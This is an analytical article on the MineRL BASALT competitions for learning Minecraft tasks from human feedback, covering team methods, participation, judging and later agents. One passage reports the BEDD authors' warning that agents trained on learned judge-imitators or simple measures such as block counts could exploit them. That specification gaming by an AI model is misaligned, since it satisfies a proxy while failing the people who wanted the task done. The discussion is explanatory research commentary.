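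The third rule assumes that an attempt gets better as it goes on. This is reasonable for a demonstration that ends with a finished waterfall, but not for an attempt in which the agent has been lost for three minutes. The agent most needed a comparison between two of its own attempts, one of which had got further with the task, but the rules could provide that only by accident.

Shah and colleagues make a similar diagnosis and expect that real human judgements would "most likely" have helped, which is plausible, but NotYourRL did not test it. The reinforcement learning stage may also have been too short. KAIROS had ruled out deep reinforcement learning partly because of the compute limit, which would still have applied with a better reward model.

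NotYourRL's final agent therefore learned from data fairly similar to what the organizers' baseline used. The team had simplified the agent's choices by dividing camera movements into steps, removing sneaking and sprinting, and banning pointless combinations such as walking forward and backward at once. The agent still did far better than the baseline on the animal pen, but it is hard to say why without a test of each change. The organizers also gave the team the $500 prize for creativity of research. The reward model was the most distinctive part of the project, but the team did not use it for the agent that came third.

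### What the agents learned from people

The submitted agents used the following human input:

| Input | KAIROS | obsidian | NotYourRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Navigation, and recorded actions for building | All behaviour | All behaviour |
| Additional human labels | 81,888 image frames | None | None |
| Hand-written behaviour | Plans and scripts for every task | A rule for when to end an attempt | None beyond limits on the available actions |
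| Online human feedback | None | None | None |

All three agents learned from human feedback by the organizers' broad definition, which includes demonstrations, but none did in the narrower sense of improving from people's evaluations of its behavior. KAIROS's labels, an intermediate case, describe what is in an image, such as a cave or an animal, but not whether the agent behaved well.

In the abstract for their *BASALT* talk, the organizers expected typical solutions to use "imitation learning, or learning from comparisons". Of these two methods, the winning teams used only imitation learning in their submitted agents. None of them used corrections, which AIcrowd had also suggested. For example, a person might watch the agent pass a good spot for a waterfall and point out that it should have made one there.

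This was partly because feedback during training required an interface that contractors could use when the organizers retrained the agent, whereas KAIROS could label recordings in advance. Even so, labeling at one frame per second would have taken KAIROS nearly 23 hours, more than twice the limit on online feedback.

### Were hand-written rules enough?

When the organizers announced the competition in July 2021, a reader objected that allowing hand-written rewards and rules of thumb weakened the test. The reader could imagine solving MakeWaterfall without any machine learning, though with an enormous amount of work, and doubted that such a solution would carry over to harder tasks. The reader argued that it would be more interesting if designers did not know the task in advance. Another reader defended the rules, saying they gave researchers easier steps towards that goal.

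Shah admitted that he was more worried about hand-written behaviour than about hand-written rewards, because these four tasks might be simple enough to script even if real-world tasks were not. But he predicted that scripts would not be enough either, unless a team put so much effort into them that building a system that learned from demonstrations would have been quicker. He also thought researchers would be embarrassed to publish a paper about solving the benchmark with special-case rules.

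KAIROS won the competition because of its result on the MakeWaterfall task, where scripts controlled almost everything the agent did after it reached the top of a mountain. The team then published a paper arguing for this combination of learning and engineering. An agent that relied on scripts also won in 2022.

Shah's prediction holds up better on the other tasks. KAIROS was slightly below average across them on the official leaderboard and well behind human players in its own test. Its scripts also depended on a learned classifier, so even the waterfall result doesn't show that rules alone were enough. Obsidian achieved almost the same overall score with half as many people and very little task-specific code, which fits Shah's view that learning could be the more efficient choice. (Neither team reported its working hours, so this is only a rough comparison.)

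The prediction is hard to prove wrong because it makes an exception for great effort, and Shah did not say how much effort would count. The scripts' shortcomings also don't show that learning succeeded where they failed. No team made much progress on building a house, whatever method it used.

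## Why did fewer people enter than hoped, and did the 2022 changes help?

Few teams in 2021 were as ambitious as the three winners. Ten teams submitted agents for all four tasks, and only about five teams used a method of their own instead of modifying or extending the organizers' behavioural cloning code. The contest had around 300 registered participants and 271 submissions, compared with around 450 participants and 1,190 submissions for MineRL Diamond.

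Most of BASALT's shortfall in submissions compared with Diamond arose after people had signed up, so publicity was probably not the main problem. BASALT had a third fewer registered participants than Diamond but 77 percent fewer submissions, or about 0.9 per participant compared with 2.6. The organizers advertised the competition on the Berkeley AI Research blog, Twitter and Hacker News, and the technology site VentureBeat and the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher also publicized it.

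### Four suspected causes

Shah and colleagues suspected that the submission system put people off, particularly because each of the four tasks needed its own agent and training code. Some people also told the organizers that the competition's web page was confusing. Without a reward function, teams found it hard to judge whether a change had improved their agent, and the public leaderboard was too unreliable to help. Even FindCave, the "easy" task, was difficult, so teams had no quick way to test ideas.

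These explanations are guesses, since the organizers had comments from some participants but did not report a survey, and people who give up early are the least likely to comment. The organizers also didn't mention that BASALT was new, while Diamond had run in previous years, so some Diamond teams may have started with working code and experience.

The submission figures fit the organizers' account, since a BASALT team learned much less from a second attempt than a Diamond team did. If this was the main cause of the low turnout, the organizers could only partly fix it, because they had designed the contest around tasks that software could not score.

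For future contests they recommended three changes:

- Allow at least three months for evaluation.
- Make the public leaderboard track the teams' standing accurately, or remove it.
- Lower the barrier to entry with additional baselines, better tutorials and easier installation.

BASALT returned in 2022 with the same four tasks. The organizers put most of their effort into the third recommendation.

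### Less time for judging and a rougher leaderboard

The 2022 timetable was tighter than the one that had caused trouble in 2021. AIcrowd's forum post *Select Submission For Final Evaluation* gave teams until 6 November to choose the agent they wanted judged, and the NeurIPS workshop began on 6 December. That left one month, compared with nearly eight weeks in 2021 and the three months the organizers had recommended.

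The original advice looks sound, because the 2022 organizers did not finish the evaluation before the NeurIPS workshop. According to the abstract for NeurIPS's *Competition results and highlights*, the workshop session covered "preliminary competition results" from the evaluation so far. In *BEDD*, Milani and colleagues report collecting the human judgements between November 2022 and January 2023, so the work continued for at least three weeks after the workshop.

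For the public leaderboard, the organizers replaced volunteers' comparisons with their own quick grades. A grade of 1 meant an agent was no better than random, 2 meant it matched the baseline, and 5 meant human level. Unlike pairwise ratings, these grades gave teams a rough idea of how far they were from doing the task properly. But each grade depended on a single recording, so an agent that finds a cave in half of its attempts could look like a success or a failure, depending on which attempt the organizers watched.

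The rules on AIcrowd described the grades as a rough ordering and excluded them from the final ranking. This was less misleading than a leaderboard that looked precise, but it was neither of the options the organizers had recommended. Milani and colleagues do not report how well the grades predicted the final order.

### An easier start

The biggest change was access to VPT (Video PreTraining), OpenAI's model trained on gameplay video. One version obtained a diamond in 20 percent of its attempts. Entrants could use VPT as they liked. For their new baseline, the organizers trained a VPT model further on demonstrations of the four tasks, again by behavioural cloning. Teams no longer had to spend most of their effort teaching an agent to walk around.

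They also had far more demonstrations. The organizers supplied 40 to 80 per task in 2021, and from 778 (BuildVillageHouse) to 5,466 (FindCave) in 2022. The 2022 demonstrations total over 600 hours according to that year's retrospective, but *BEDD* gives 361 hours for the published collection, which matches its 26 million frames at 20 frames per second.

Players manually ended 95 percent of these demonstrations, and *BEDD* generously counts each of those as a success. One player quit a FindCave attempt in under two seconds, probably by misclicking. Others did the task but failed to stop, including one who found caves in 67 recordings and then kept exploring. An agent that copies those recordings would learn to leave the cave. The known cases make up less than 1 percent of the data, so they probably matter little, but nobody checked every video.

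AIcrowd's *Welcome to NeurIPS 2022* announced one change that made the contest harder, a new version of the simulator that gave agents much the same view and controls as a human player. To craft an item, for example, an agent now had to open the inventory and move the mouse to the right place. VPT already used these controls, but training an agent from scratch was more difficult than in 2021.

The organizers added an introductory track for newcomers, with an ordinary reward function. The agent had to obtain a diamond and craft it into a shovel, earning points at each stage and 2,048 for the shovel. Software ran each agent 20 times and kept its best score. A VPT model that finds a diamond in one attempt out of five has about a 99 percent chance of finding one in 20 attempts, so a newcomer could get a respectable score without inventing anything. The organizers wanted the track to teach people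 how to use the software and submit an agent, but it did not teach them how to improve an agent without a reward function.

The organizers also set aside $5,000 for research prizes, which a team could win without scoring well. They invited negative results, such as evidence that having people correct an agent does not help. They offered a separate $100,000 award for any agent that reached human level on at least three tasks. Human level meant that judges preferred the agent's attempts to human demonstrations at least half the time, and no agent reached it on any task.

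### Did more people take part?

Milani and colleagues published participation figures for both years in the 2022 retrospective. They counted 358 individuals for 2021, more than the earlier estimate of about 300. The last two rows below come from dividing submissions by teams and from counting the teams above the baseline on each final leaderboard.

| | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 37 | 63 |
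| Individuals | 358 | 446 |
| Submissions | 271 | 504 |
| Submissions per team | 7.3 | 8.0 |
| Teams above the baseline | 7 | 8 |

Submissions rose by 86 percent, mostly because there were more teams. The average team submitted only slightly more often, so the new leaderboard probably didn't make it much easier to improve an agent step by step. The organizers credited part of the increase to the introductory track. The 2022 retrospective does not make clear whether the total of 504 includes entries to that track. If it does, submissions to the four main tasks rose by less than 86 percent.

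Milani and colleagues concluded that the additional teams were probably less experienced, because the number of teams that beat the baseline had hardly changed. They reported 10 such teams in 2021 and 11 in 2022, but the final leaderboards show seven and eight. The leaderboards list 10 and 11 teams in total, so the organizers may have counted every team listed.

The correction does not affect their argument, since the number rose by one either way. But the 2022 baseline started from VPT and was probably harder to beat, so the nearly unchanged count is weak evidence that the number of capable teams stayed the same.

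### Better judging

In 2022 the organizers recruited judges through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Workers needed at least 10,000 accepted jobs, an acceptance rate of 99 percent and a basic knowledge of Minecraft. For each pair of videos, they chose the better player or called a draw, then explained their choice in writing. They also answered specific questions, such as which player had harmed the village less.

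The organizers checked the written reasons for signs of careless work, such as duplicated or irrelevant text. They removed 417 answers, about 12 percent of the total, and kept 3,049 from 65 workers. No worker supplied more than about a tenth of the answers, so the ranking depended less on a few people's tastes than it had in 2021.

In 2022, draws made up 28 percent of the judges' answers on FindCave, 31 percent on MakeWaterfall and 44 percent on each of the two village tasks. The new pool of judges may explain some of the fall from 80 percent in 2021, but the choice of players may explain more. The players included two human experts and an agent that acted at random, and a match between an expert and a weak agent should rarely end in a draw. About a third of the possible pairings among the 17 players involved at least one of these three, so the lower draw rate alone does not show that the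 teams' agents had become easier to tell apart.

Including those players also gave the ranking the human reference point that it had lacked in 2021.

### Scripts win again

These are the normalised scores of selected players in 2022:

| Player | Average | FindCave | MakeWaterfall | CreateVillageAnimalPen | BuildVillageHouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 2 | 2.43 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 |
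| Human 1 | 2.17 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 |
| GoUp | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 |
| UniTeam | 0.13 | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| voggite | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 |
| Baseline | −0.32 | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 |
| KAIROS | −0.36 | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 |
| Random | −1.35 | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 |

(The text of the 2022 retrospective gives GoUp's overall score as 2.09, but its four task scores average 0.73.)

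GoUp, a team from the games company NetEase, won with much the same approach that KAIROS had used in 2021. A VPT model moved the agent around, networks trained on about 26,000 labelled images recognised caves, animals, flat ground and mountain tops, and scripts controlled the rest of the agent's behaviour. On BuildVillageHouse, where no team had made much progress the year before, GoUp wrote separate scripts for pillars, walls and doors. The agent used straight lines in the image to stay facing the right way. It scored 1.11, while no other team's agent scored above 0.04.

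The judges' answers to more specific questions showed what the scripts lacked. GoUp's agent came closer to the human players in how often it created a waterfall than in how well it chose a location and took a picture. A program that checked only for a waterfall would not have detected this, so the result supports the organizers' decision to use human judges.

The second- and third-placed teams relied more on the demonstrations. UniTeam's agent used VPT to search the demonstrations for the moment most similar to its own situation, then copied what the human player had done next. It searched again when the two situations became too different, or after 128 steps (about six seconds). Voggite trained a small network on VPT's representation of each frame and gave rare actions more weight. It also added hand-written rules for actions that mark a new stage of the task. For example, once the agent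 had poured the water, it should start climbing down to take the picture.

Unlike these three methods, the one from KAIROS, the previous year's winner, used people's judgements of the agent's behaviour. The team dropped its scripts and trained a reward model on people's comparisons of videos of the agent, a step NotYourRL had lacked time for. It combined this model with IQ-Learn, obsidian's imitation method, so that the agent learned from both the demonstrations and the predicted rewards.

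KAIROS finished ninth of the 11 listed teams, with an average of −0.36 against the baseline's −0.32. The difference is almost certainly too small to show which was better, but an agent that also had human feedback should have done better than one that only copied demonstrations. KABasalt, which also planned to learn from preferences, scored −0.38 and struggled with incompatible software.

This isn't strong evidence against preference learning. Teams faced the same limits on training time and human feedback as in 2021, and Milani and colleagues note in *BEDD* that VPT's size makes it difficult to train on new tasks. The competition also didn't test KAIROS's agent against the same agent trained without preferences. The results do show that a team trying to win in 2022 had good reason to write scripts instead.

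The organizers recognised this conflict. Each of their five advisers chose a team for a $1,000 research prize. KAIROS received one, and KABasalt and UniTeam received two each. The organizers thought KAIROS had followed the contest's intent closely, and recommended that future contests offer diverse baselines to show entrants what the organizers wanted. They had also asked for more baselines in their 2021 retrospective, but in 2022 they again built theirs on behavioural cloning.

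### The tasks after the contests

In 2023, Milani and colleagues turned the 2022 material into a public benchmark, *BEDD*, which contains the demonstrations, the judges' comparisons, and code for training an agent and collecting further judgements. A researcher can compare a new agent with recordings of the 17 existing players without paying people to rank those players again. The new agent still needs human judges, which the benchmark's rules require for final results.

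The authors also suggested training software to imitate the judges, as a quick check during development. This would address the lack of a score, which the organizers had blamed for low participation, but it would bring back the risk of specification gaming. The authors gave a similar warning about simpler measures, such as counting the blocks an agent places, because an agent trained on them could easily exploit them.

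Researchers were still using the four tasks in October 2026. In *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested an agent called Mirror. One part of Mirror generates a short video of what a skilled player would do next, and a second part predicts which keys and mouse movements would produce that video. The second part starts with random guesses and trains on examples of what its actions really do.

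The researchers trained the first part on 2,946 hours of gameplay and then on the BASALT demonstrations, using only the video and not the record of the players' actions. The second part needed just five hours of play in the game. They reported how often each agent succeeded, instead of asking people to compare videos:

| Task | Mirror | UniTeam | GoUp | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 82% | 64% | 36% | 95% |
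| MakeWaterfall | 36% | 0% | 36% | 100% |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 0% | 0% | 18% | 95% |
| BuildVillageHouse | 0% | 0% | 91% | 100% |

The agents' percentages are all multiples of one-eleventh, which suggests one attempt in each of the 11 test worlds that *BEDD* lists for a task. With so few attempts, Mirror's true success rate on MakeWaterfall, measured at 36 percent, could be anywhere from about 11 to 69 percent. The cave result is still impressive. Every agent that learned its behaviour failed the pen and house tasks, including several newer models that take instructions in words.

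Ryu and colleagues believe that Mirror is the first agent to complete MakeWaterfall through learned behaviour alone. They may have overlooked obsidian's agent, which in 2021 learned to place the water, stay nearby and end the attempt, though Shah and colleagues gave no success rate for it.

How well GoUp did at building houses depends heavily on the scoring method. Its scripts had a success rate of 91 percent, against 100 percent for human players. The gap was much wider in the judges' scores from 2022, which were 1.11 for GoUp and about 2.3 for the humans. The scripts usually built something that counted as a house, but evidently people did not like the result as much as an expert's.

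General-purpose AI agents have meanwhile completed far longer tasks in Minecraft. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes how four agents running Google's Gemini 4 Argon model defeated the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss, in 27 hours and 14 minutes. This was the only goal they were given, and they wrote 2,783 programs and died 605 times before achieving it. The goal was unambiguous, and the game's server recorded the win.

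The agents controlled their characters through code, using a library that gave them a list of nearby blocks, even those behind solid rock. BASALT's rules banned such information. The run therefore tested long-term planning, programming and teamwork, but not whether an agent can work out from a screen what people want and do it to their satisfaction. Faldor and colleagues add that playing from the screen with a keyboard and mouse remains much harder.
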